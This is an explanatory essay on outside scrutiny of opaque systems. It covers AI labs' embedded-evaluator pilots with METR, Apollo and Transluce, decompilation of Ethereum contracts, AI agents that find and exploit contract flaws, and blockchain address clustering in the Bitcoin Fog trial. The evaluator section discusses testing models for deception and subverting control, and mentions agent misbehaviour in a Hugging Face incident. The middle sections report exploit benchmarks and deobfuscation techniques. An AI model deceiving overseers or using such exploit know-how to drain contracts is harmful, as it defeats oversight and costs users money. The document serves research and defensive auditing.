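Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that the negotiations involved editorial restrictions until October. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended removing material to protect confidential information.

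The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched could make employees less willing to speak openly to evaluators. The bar on working at two companies also has a drawback, because few people have the skills for this work and those who have seen several companies can compare them.

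Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for some secrecy because criminals could use part of the safety-relevant information, and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

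This division of labour works only if an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion based on evidence the public cannot see. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where this private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

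When a company withholds evidence that counts against it, an evaluator with the right to say so can tell readers which way the evidence points, though they still cannot judge it for themselves. An agreement that protects this right can allow a good deal of redaction without making the review worthless. An agreement that lets the company delete or soften the evaluator's conclusion protects the company's reputation as much as its secrets.

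Disclosure is hardest to settle when the finding is itself a company secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If an unusual training method made a model more deceptive, for example, a report could hardly explain the danger without describing the method. So far, the company has usually decided such cases.

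### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's own programme with Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce. The terms differ, and Transluce and Apollo have published much of theirs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like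 access.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models is more serious because an unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator working under these terms who found the same behaviour in advance could not have published it.

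The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redaction, so the evaluators can take both their findings and their disputes to people who can question OpenAI's managers. But the committee is part of the foundation's own board, and the public will not see what it receives.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a larger plan, in which a team of six works at OpenAI for four months. The team would examine whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information,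 including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

Such a rule prevents an evaluator from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also gives the company some control over one of the evaluator's best sources. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed such conversations, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved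 list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and he thinks it plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord. He argues that it does not meet Altman's September promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR has a narrow assignment but more freedom. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within the agreed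 access.

### The dispute in December

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Faisal (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

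Outsiders can't tell from these statements what OpenAI offered or when. Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that more might have followed. But Apollo's four questions cover training, testing and use inside the company, and Apollo could answer at most a fraction of them by examining one part of one model's training. Because Apollo was free to describe the limits of its work, the disagreement at least became public before anyone could mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

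Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 December. The outcome matters beyond this pilot because, as Faisal notes, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models, and has pointed to third parties such as Apollo as the alternative. The strength of that argument depends on the access those third parties get.

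## Ethereum programs published without source code

Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could examine, but investigators of Ethereum smart contracts can download the bytecode freely. Many developers never publish their source code, however. In *Erays*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how common contracts without published source code were and built a tool of the same name to make them readable.

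Researchers collected all 1,024,886 contracts on Ethereum up to 3 January 2018. Most were copies, and only 34,328 had distinct bytecode. To find which had public source code, the researchers used Etherscan, a website where developers can post their source code. Etherscan compiles it and confirms that the result matches the bytecode on the ledger. The researchers compiled the posted programs with 35 versions of the compiler and found no match for 26,594 of the distinct contracts, or 77 per cent. These held about $3.1 billion and accounted for 32 per cent of transactions with contracts.

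The share of Ethereum contracts without source code depends on which contracts are counted. *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of all Ethereum contracts lack verified source code. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about 15 per cent among the 50,000 most active contracts.

### From bytecode to readable code

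Decompilation means working back from bytecode to something like source code. Ethereum's programs keep their working numbers on a stack, a pile in which most instructions take numbers from the top and put the result back there. The first step is to split the bytecode into instructions. This is a fragment based on an example from Zhou and colleagues, with the bytes in hexadecimal notation:

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
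|---|---|---|
| 60 01 | PUSH1 | Puts the number 1 on the stack |
| 54 | SLOAD | Replaces it with the number stored in slot 1 |
| 81 | DUP2 | Copies the second number from the top |
| 10 | LT | Compares the top two numbers: 1 if the top one is smaller, otherwise 0 |
| 15 | ISZERO | Turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 |
| 60 65 | PUSH1 | Puts a position in the program, 0x65, on the stack |
| 57 | JUMPI | Continues from that position unless the result above was 0 |

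Next, Erays recovers the control flow, the order in which parts of the program can run. It groups instructions into blocks that always run from start to finish and works out which blocks can follow each one. After this fragment, the program continues either at position 0x65 or with the next instruction. Sometimes an earlier block has put the position to jump to on the stack, so Erays simulates the stack along each path to find it.

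Some programmers hide the control flow by having the program compute its jump destinations as it runs. Yang and colleagues get around this with a tool called SKANF. Ethereum requires a marker at every position a program may jump to, so SKANF lists all the markers and replaces each hidden jump with a series of visible tests that compare the computed value with each marked position in turn and jump to the one that matches.

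The tool then turns stack operations into variables by giving each place on the stack a name. If the stack held three numbers before the fragment, and s2 is the top one, the seven instructions reduce to one line:

if s2 ≥ storage[1], go to 0x65

For example, if slot 1 holds a limit of 100, the program jumps when s2 is 120 and continues when it is 80. Larger patterns of jumps reveal loops and if-else branches.

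Investigators identify functions by their selectors. A selector is the first four bytes of a hash of the function's signature, which consists of its name and the types of its inputs. For example, the signature transfer(address,uint256), for a function that sends tokens, has the selector 0xa9059cbb. The data in a transaction calling this function starts with those four bytes, followed by the recipient's address and the amount. The contract's opening code compares the selector with those of its public functions and jumps to the one that matches, so investigators can see where each public function begins.

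Analysts cannot compute a function's signature from its selector, so they look it up in public lists. Different signatures can share a selector, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible selectors. Among 77,000 random signatures, there is an even chance that at least two share one. Even the right name does not show what a function does. Zhou and colleagues found 1,759 different versions of the transfer function across 9,424 distinct contracts. If no list contains the signature, a tool such as *SigRec* (2023) can work out the input types from the bytecode. For example, code that keeps only 160 bits of an input probably expects an address, because Ethereum addresses have that length.

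The last step is to infer what the contract stores from how the program uses it, because the lasting data sit in numbered slots without names. If the program allows withdrawals only when the caller's address matches the one in slot 0, that slot probably holds the owner's address. Tables, such as a list of customers' balances, are harder to recognise, and Erays could not present them concisely.

Zhou and colleagues tested Erays by replaying the latest transaction of each of 15,855 contracts, and it failed in 3.2 per cent of cases. Its output follows the bytecode closely but won't compile.

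### Exchanges, trading programs and a game

The opaque wallet with the largest balance held $597 million and belonged to Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange. Zhou and colleagues worked out that a withdrawal needed approval from two of three administrators. One of the three had never used the wallet, so the wallet's past transactions would not have revealed the whole rule. Another Gemini wallet imposed a waiting period and had a timing problem that could make the exchange receive two different records of the same withdrawal. A bank would normally keep such rules private, but Gemini had put them on a public ledger, where outsiders could decode them.

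The researchers also examined programs that buy a token at one price and sell it at a higher one in the same transaction. One group of these programs disguised its inputs by combining them with a fixed number. That number was in the bytecode, so anyone who decompiled the program could recover the inputs.

CryptoKitties was a game in which people bred and traded virtual cats, some of them worth a lot of money. Its developers published most of the code but withheld the function that mixes the parents' genes, so that players couldn't calculate how to breed a rare cat. Zhou and colleagues needed three hours of work to write a program that gave exactly the same results. They used it to show that players could improve their chances by choosing certain parents and timing the birth. Other teams had tried to infer the rules from past transactions, a method that can miss rare events such as some mutations.

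### How well language models do it

Older decompilers produce accurate but awkward code, while language models write more readable code but may guess. *Augmenting Smart Contract Decompiler Output through Fine-grained Dependency Analysis* (Liao, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches, using a conventional analysis to guide a small language model. In a test on 465 functions, 90 per cent of the variable types the system reported were correct, and it found 89 per cent of the true ones.

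Qin and colleagues set the harder task of writing complete source code from the bytecode of 600 contracts. If the code did not compile, the model could try once more with the compiler's error message. They chose contracts with published source code to check the answers. They ran each original and its reconstruction on the same inputs, more than 227,000 in total, and compared the returned values, errors, log entries and changes to stored data.

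| Model | Contracts that compiled | Public functions found | Functions that passed every test | Perfect contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 85% | 28% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 59% | 29% | 42 |
| GLM-5 | 67% | 58% | 21% | 18 |

No model got more than two of the 200 hardest contracts completely right. Opus failed on over a quarter of all the contracts before testing because its answers did not follow the required format. The models also relied on the public lists of signatures. When Qin and colleagues withheld these from GPT-5.3-Codex for 60 contracts, slightly more of its programs compiled, but the share of functions that behaved correctly fell from 31 to 16 per cent.

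These results probably understate what an investigator can do today, because newer models have since appeared and an agent could repeatedly test and correct its reconstruction. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack and Apple's Finder from the shipped programs. An investigator of a smart contract also has the original bytecode and can run it on a private copy of the blockchain to check any claim about it.

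### What the code leaves out

Many contracts depend on information from outside the ledger. An insurance contract that pays farmers after a drought, for example, needs rainfall figures. The bytecode shows which account the contract accepts these figures from, but not whether they are accurate.

The code that a contract runs can also change. Proxies are contracts with little code of their own that pass each transaction on to a second contract. Qin and colleagues removed the duplicates from a random sample of a million Ethereum contracts and found that about 17 per cent of the rest were proxies of the simplest kind. These normally keep the same second contract, but an upgradeable proxy stores the second contract's address in a slot, and its owner can replace that address. The ledger records the change, so investigators can detect it afterwards, but they cannot predict it from the current code.

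The code also doesn't show what its owner intends. A function that lets the owner empty the contract might be meant to rescue customers' money in an emergency or to steal it. The developers of CryptoKitties, who knew the game's secret rules, promised not to play. To check whether they kept that promise, an investigator would need evidence beyond the code to find out who owned the players' addresses.

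### AI agents that find flaws

Analysis that reveals a fraud can also reveal a mistake that lets a stranger take a contract's money. *teEther* (Krupp and Rossow, 2018) presented a program that, without AI, automatically produced working attacks on 815 of 38,757 distinct contracts. AI agents can now look for a wider range of flaws.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they developed in a research programme with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets the contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and up to an hour. It succeeds if it makes a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Given eight attempts per contract, ten models together succeeded on 207 and took $550 million in simulated money.

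The models might have read about some of these thefts in training. On thefts after their training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, worth up to $4.6 million. The researchers then tried Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, with attacks worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so a thief would have made a profit of only $218, but models have since become cheaper and better.

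EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests AI agents on 117 serious flaws that human auditors had found in 40 audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says agents must find the flaws, repair them without breaking the program, and exploit them on an isolated blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 per cent on exploitation, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The best launch results were much lower for finding flaws (45.6 per cent) and repairing them (41.5 per cent), according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Agents sometimes stopped searching after finding one flaw, which is enough for a theft but leaves an audit incomplete.

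The scores depend heavily on the test. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) warned that public records of flaws often include disputed and invalid ones, which can change how tools rank. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models used had been released. The best agent identified 65 per cent of the flaws, but all 110 attempts at a complete attack failed.

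Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of the thefts tested, which were reported in 2026, and took $35 million in simulation. The stronger model explains part of the difference, but the set-up probably mattered too. Anthropic's agents had eight attempts per contract, and in the original SCONE-bench they started with a million units of currency, whereas Peng's agents had to obtain the tokens for an attack themselves. The newer result is the better guide to what a well-equipped thief could do.

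### Does hiding the code help?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should remain safe if the enemy captured it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system". The Gemini wallet met this standard. Anyone with the right tools could read its rule of two administrators out of three, but a thief would still have needed the administrators' secret keys. The CryptoKitties function did not meet it, because its only protection was that players did not know how it worked.

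Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-protected system can make an attacker's job harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give the owners a false sense of security and it excludes outsiders who might have reported a flaw.

Yang and colleagues ran SKANF on 6,554 trading programs without published source code and found flaws in 1,046. It produced working attacks on 394 of these, with more than $10.6 million at risk. The researchers also found 104 real attacks on such programs, which had cost the owners about $2.76 million. In another case, a thief took $51,056 from a heavily disguised contract by exploiting a well-known kind of flaw. An existing security tool detected part of the problem but rated the risk as low, because the disguise hid the more serious part.

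AI has added an argument for withholding source code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) warns that agents can use published source code to mount large-scale attacks. SCONE-bench supports this worry, since all 2,849 recent contracts had published source code. The models' poor decompilation scores also suggest that attacking a contract without its source still requires some extra effort. But a thief can work from an imperfect reconstruction, because it is enough to understand the faulty part and test the attack on a private copy of the blockchain.

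Hiding the source therefore delays reverse engineering, probably by less each year. It also deprives ordinary users of the easiest way to check the programs they trust with their money. The 2026 warning does not call for an end to publication, but looks for defences that would keep source code open to the public and to auditors.

Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from this history, particularly about inviting criticism and agreeing in advance how to handle reports of flaws. They also see limits to the comparison. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, and developers who publish the measures they train for may make those measures easier to game. They cite Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a closer parallel than computer security, because flaws in both biology and AI are hard to fix. Flaws in many smart contracts are also hard to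 fix.

### Reporting a flaw that nobody can patch

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the developer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing, a practice Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. Full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, can expose users before a repair exists.

A flaw in a smart contract may be impossible to repair. The owner of an upgradeable contract can install corrected code, although this ability to change the code also makes the contract harder to trust. If the code cannot be changed, the owner can at most stop the contract or move the money out, and only if the program allows it.

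Xiao and colleagues faced this problem with the two new flaws their agents had found. They wrote to the developers of one contract, using contact details in the source code, but got no answer. While they were working with SEAL, a security group, to rescue the money, an anonymous outsider recovered it and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a thief independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

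Publishing a flaw gives thieves instructions while the contract's owner may be unable to respond, which is the argument for delay. Copied code increases the danger, because a public description of one faulty contract could expose all its copies. In one SCONE-bench problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus searched more thoroughly for other contracts with the same flaw.

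Those copies are also a reason to disclose, because their owners and users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they do not know about. After a warning, many users could withdraw their money, and others could avoid depositing any. A thief can find the same flaw without a disclosure, as happened with the second contract, although a detailed warning might have led a thief to it sooner.

Yang and colleagues sent their findings to the affected owners through a messaging service for blockchain accounts, tested their attacks only on a private copy of Ethereum, and withheld the addresses of faulty contracts unless thieves had already attacked them and the flaws were public. However, they also released SKANF, which owners can use to check their own programs but thieves can use to search for the withheld addresses. Xiao and colleagues defended releasing SCONE-bench, arguing that thieves already have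 strong financial reasons to build such tools and that defenders need them to test their contracts.

If nobody can patch a contract, a short, fixed delay before publishing a flaw seems better than publishing it immediately or staying silent indefinitely. During the delay, the investigator can try to reach the owner and arrange a rescue. If that fails, a warning to withdraw, without technical details, gives users a chance to act before thieves know exactly where to look, though thieves will also learn that a flaw exists.

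An owner who fraudulently built in a way to take everyone's deposits already knows about it, so reporting it to them privately would only give them time to use it. If only the owner can use it, the investigator can reveal it publicly right away without helping other thieves. If the same contract also has a flaw that anyone could exploit, the investigator can leave that flaw out of the first report.

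## Tracing Bitcoin payments as evidence in the Bitcoin Fog trial

Decompiling an Ethereum contract shows what the program does, but not who owns the addresses that use it. In criminal cases about Bitcoin, ownership is usually the main question. In March 2024, a jury in Washington, D.C., found that Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish citizen, had run Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed its customers' coins to make them hard to trace. Part of the evidence came from Reactor, a program that groups Bitcoin addresses by their presumed owner. The company Chainalysis makes Reactor and sells it to police forces and banks.

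### Addresses that pay together

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and it needs a signature made with each address's secret key. Investigators therefore assume that addresses that pay together have the same owner, which they call the co-spend rule. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, noted in 2008 that such payments would reveal common ownership. The court's ruling in the Sterlingov case quotes a 2013 paper by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, who called the rule "quite safe" because several owners would have to reveal their keys to each other to make such a payment. *Heuristic*, a guide on the website of a Florida criminal defence lawyer, reproduces long passages of the ruling, including this one.

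Suppose Anna owns addresses A, B and C. She makes one payment from A and B together, and later another from B and C. Because B appears in both payments, the software puts all three addresses in one group, or cluster. It has also correctly grouped D and E, which belong to Ben. If Anna and Ben then make one joint payment from C and D, the software merges all five addresses, and Anna appears to have made all of Ben's payments.

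Anna and Ben can make a joint payment without revealing their keys, since each can sign separately for their own address. CoinJoin services arrange such payments between strangers to defeat the co-spend rule. Elizabeth Bisbee, head of investigations at Chainalysis's government branch, told the court that the company can detect these payments and leave them out. The defence's expert agreed that most tracing companies can recognise payments made through Wasabi, a common CoinJoin program. Neither statement shows how many joint payments the companies miss.

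### Guessing which address receives the change

Investigators can also follow the change from a payment. The court gave the example of a wallet with three addresses holding 1.5, 2 and 3 bitcoins, whose owner wants to pay 4.5. If the owner uses the second and third addresses, the payment must empty both, so 4.5 bitcoins go to the seller and the other 0.5, less a fee, goes to a change address that the owner controls. The ledger shows both receiving addresses but doesn't identify which is the change address. Investigators have to guess which one to add to the owner's cluster, and they add the seller's address by mistake if they guess wrong.

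A wallet that makes many small payments from one large sum creates a peel chain, in which each payment sends the remaining money to a new change address. Bisbee explained that if money from the last address in the chain is later combined in a single payment with money from an address at the beginning, this confirms that the whole chain belongs to one wallet.

Without such confirmation, investigators rely on clues such as round amounts or the habits of a particular wallet program. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many of these clues on transactions whose change address was already known. These are some of the results:

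| Rule for picking the change | Picked it correctly | Missed it (false negatives) | Picked the other address (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount that is less round, judged by its last two digits | 46.7% | 53.3% | 1.2% |
| The output later spent with the same lock-time setting (the earliest time a payment may enter the ledger) | 30.7% | 69.3% | 0.3% |
| The amount that is smaller than every sum paid in | 30.6% | 69.4% | 2.6% |
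| The address in the same format as the payer's | 23.7% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| The output later spent in a payment with the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 71.7% | 12.9% |

Most of these rules fail to pick an address far more often than they pick the wrong one. When the lock-time rule picks an address, it is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, assuming that each payment has one change address and one other. The last rule in the table is wrong 31 per cent of the time.

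The co-spend rule also misses some addresses. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), it can identify more than 69 per cent of the addresses in the wallets of lightweight Bitcoin programs, which do not store the whole ledger. That figure doesn't measure how often the rule wrongly groups addresses that belong to different people.

None of these figures is an error rate for Reactor, which combines three methods. The first is the co-spend rule. The second uses rules tailored to a particular service's habits. For example, one darknet market (a hidden website that sells mostly illegal goods) paid higher fees on larger transactions, which helped Chainalysis recognise its addresses. The court cited a 2022 paper by George Kappos and colleagues, who found that large services are more predictable because they automate their payments. The third uses information from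 outside the ledger, such as leaked data and records that exchanges share.

### Why one error can spread

Small error rates add up when software makes many guesses. If it relies on 100 independent guesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false link is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

A single false link merges two whole clusters. If they contain m and n addresses, the link wrongly assigns m × n pairs of addresses to the same owner. That is 3 × 2 = 6 pairs for Anna and Ben, but two million for clusters of 1,000 and 2,000 addresses. Any address the software later links to either cluster also joins the combined one.

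A high accuracy rate can hide such an error. If the software correctly groups 100,000 addresses but wrongly adds Anna's three to the cluster, 99.997 per cent of the cluster is right, but all three of Anna's addresses are assigned to the wrong owner.

### How Bitcoin Fog mixed coins

Bitcoin Fog opened in 2011. A 2023 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on Sterlingov's seized funds, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how it worked. Customers paid bitcoins into a randomly generated account, and the service gradually moved them into a common pool. It then paid customers from the pool at a separate address, at random times and in random amounts, minus a fee of 2 to 2.5 per cent. A customer who deposited 10 bitcoins might receive 3, then 5, then 1.8, all in coins that other people had deposited.

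This made it very hard to connect a customer's withdrawals with their deposits, but it did not hide the service itself. Bitcoin Fog held the keys to the pool, so when it paid from several addresses at once, the co-spend rule could connect those addresses. *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), an article by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the government's experts used Reactor to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the service. They then traced payments between these addresses, several darknet markets and Sterlingov.

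### A customer or the operator?

Sterlingov testified that it was his "common security practice" to mix his coins at Bitcoin Fog before depositing them at the exchange Kraken, but he still denies having run the service. Even accurate tracing of payments between him and Bitcoin Fog could not settle whether he ran it, because a regular customer would leave similar traces. The clusters were better evidence of the size of the business and its dealings with darknet markets.

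To identify the operator, prosecutors also used internet records, online forum posts and material found in Sterlingov's possession. They argued that he had paid for Bitcoin Fog's domain name through a series of transfers from his own accounts, which an ordinary customer would have no reason to do. According to *Sterlingov Appeal*, an article by L33tz and Baydakova in a publication critical of financial surveillance, the tracing began with 36 bitcoins that left an account in his name at the exchange Mt. Gox. The coins went to an address outside the exchange, which the government's chart showed as a piggy bank with a question mark. The government's expert then followed the money in several steps to Bitcoin Fog.

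Such a chain gets weaker with every step, because coins can change owners without the ledger showing it. If the chance that the money keeps the same owner is 90 per cent at each of four steps, the chance that it does so throughout is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

The internet records concerned an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Someone had used it to log in to Sterlingov's account at Liberty Reserve, an online payment service, and to accounts that had dealt with Bitcoin Fog. Some of these logins were only a minute apart, and one login to a Bitcoin Fog-related account came between two logins to Sterlingov's account. Experts have argued that the IP address probably belonged to a VPN, a service through which many unrelated people can share one address.

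### An error rate that nobody recorded

The defence wanted to exclude all evidence based on Reactor, calling the software "junk science" with no known error rate or peer review. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival tracing company CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. According to Atlas21, a Bitcoin news site, Bisbee testified that she was "unaware" of scientific evidence on Reactor's accuracy.

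In US federal courts, the judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it. The side offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

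After hearings in the summer of 2023, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia admitted the evidence in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He acknowledged that some of the methods had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors, but found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, too cautious. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) explains how the court dealt with each of the four questions. Experts on both sides had largely reproduced Reactor's results. Academics had widely approved the co-spend rule, as had Still, who called it "highly reliable". Police and businesses also used the software routinely.

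On the error rate, the court relied on several informal checks:

- FBI agents sent money through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them.
- A cooperating defendant, whose identity is confidential, reviewed clustered addresses and found that 99.9146 per cent were correct.
- The FBI's expert, Luke Scholl, said investigators checked Reactor's attributions every day by demanding records from exchanges, and that the records consistently agreed.
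- Bisbee said she did not know of a single false positive.

These checks make it unlikely that the clusters were largely wrong, but they are a poor substitute for an error rate. The FBI's test was so small that a program whose attributions were right only half the time would still get all four right about once in 16 attempts. The second check found a high percentage of correct addresses, but it didn't measure how many were missed, and that percentage can be high even when clusters have been wrongly merged. If it applied to the Bitcoin Fog cluster, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would not belong there.

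Scholl's daily checks are probably the best evidence, because exchanges know which addresses are theirs. But secret mixers and darknet markets don't answer subpoenas, so the checks show less about Reactor's performance on services like Bitcoin Fog. Bisbee's statement has limited value if nobody collected the errors in one place.

Reactor's second method uses rules based on a service's habits, and Still considered it "error-prone". The court doubted this because CipherTrace was developing its own version of the method. A competitor has a reason to criticise Chainalysis, but Bisbee worked for Chainalysis, whose product was in dispute. The court also noted that the third method's outside information had played only a very limited part in the analysis.

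Moss had to decide only whether the jury could hear the Reactor evidence and the objections to it, not whether Reactor was right about every address. But the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence had advised in 2023 that judges should receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. The industry had little incentive to produce an estimate if courts would accept its evidence without one.

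### Public data, private software

In most of the earlier cases, outsiders tried to examine a system or records that a company kept private. In the Sterlingov trial, the ledger was public, but a company working with the prosecution owned the software that interpreted it, which put the accused in the position of the outsider.

Sterlingov's lawyers demanded Reactor's source code. In June 2023, the judge rejected their first request as too broad and told them to find an expert who could explain what to look for in the code. They later asked for much more of Chainalysis's software, along with internal documents and training materials.

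Chainalysis (2023) argued in a court filing that the defence had still not given a specific reason for needing its code. Both the company and prosecutors said that anyone could check a clustering result against the transactions on the public ledger. Chainalysis also said that the code contained trade secrets, that a reader could use it to recreate the product, and that a confidentiality order would not be enough protection. It attacked the defence's proposed expert, Bryan Bishop, as unqualified and biased, partly because he had publicly supported mixers.

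As a compromise, Judge Moss told the government in August 2023 to obtain three things from Chainalysis and pass them on to the defence: the assumptions behind the rules based on a service's habits, an explanation of how the software handled CoinJoin payments, and a list of any manual changes. The defence received the details under a protective order, because criminals could use them to avoid detection. The document containing these details did not exist when the government's two experts wrote their reports, so the FBI's expert had relied on Reactor without it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a ruling in a later dispute over keeping this material sealed.

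Chainalysis's main argument is strong for the co-spend rule. If the software groups addresses A and C because each paid together with B, anyone can look up both payments. An expert with the right instructions can also repeat the steps based on a service's habits. But two people getting the same result from the same rule does not show that the rule is correct. If a CoinJoin payment has combined Anna's addresses with Ben's, everyone who applies the co-spend rule without noticing the CoinJoin will make the same mistake.

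Checking also takes time and money. The judge wrote that a person could test particular clusters with the public data, a pencil, a pad of paper and hours of work. At a minute per address, checking the whole Bitcoin Fog cluster would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Rival software is much faster, but the defence needs an expert who has it. In its 2023 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that Sterlingov needed his seized money to pay his chosen lawyers, who also had expert fees to cover, but refused to release the money.

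TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* (2024), an opinion piece, describes the case as part of a rise of "black-box justice" that began with DNA profiling. But the source code might not have helped the defence much, because it would not show how often Reactor's assumptions fail. A better test would use addresses whose owners are known to an independent body but not to Chainalysis. The company could run its software on them without revealing its code, and that body could count the addresses it missed and those it wrongly grouped together. Exchanges could supply some of the addresses, though a fair sample from mixers and darknet markets would be harder to find.

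### The verdict and the appeal

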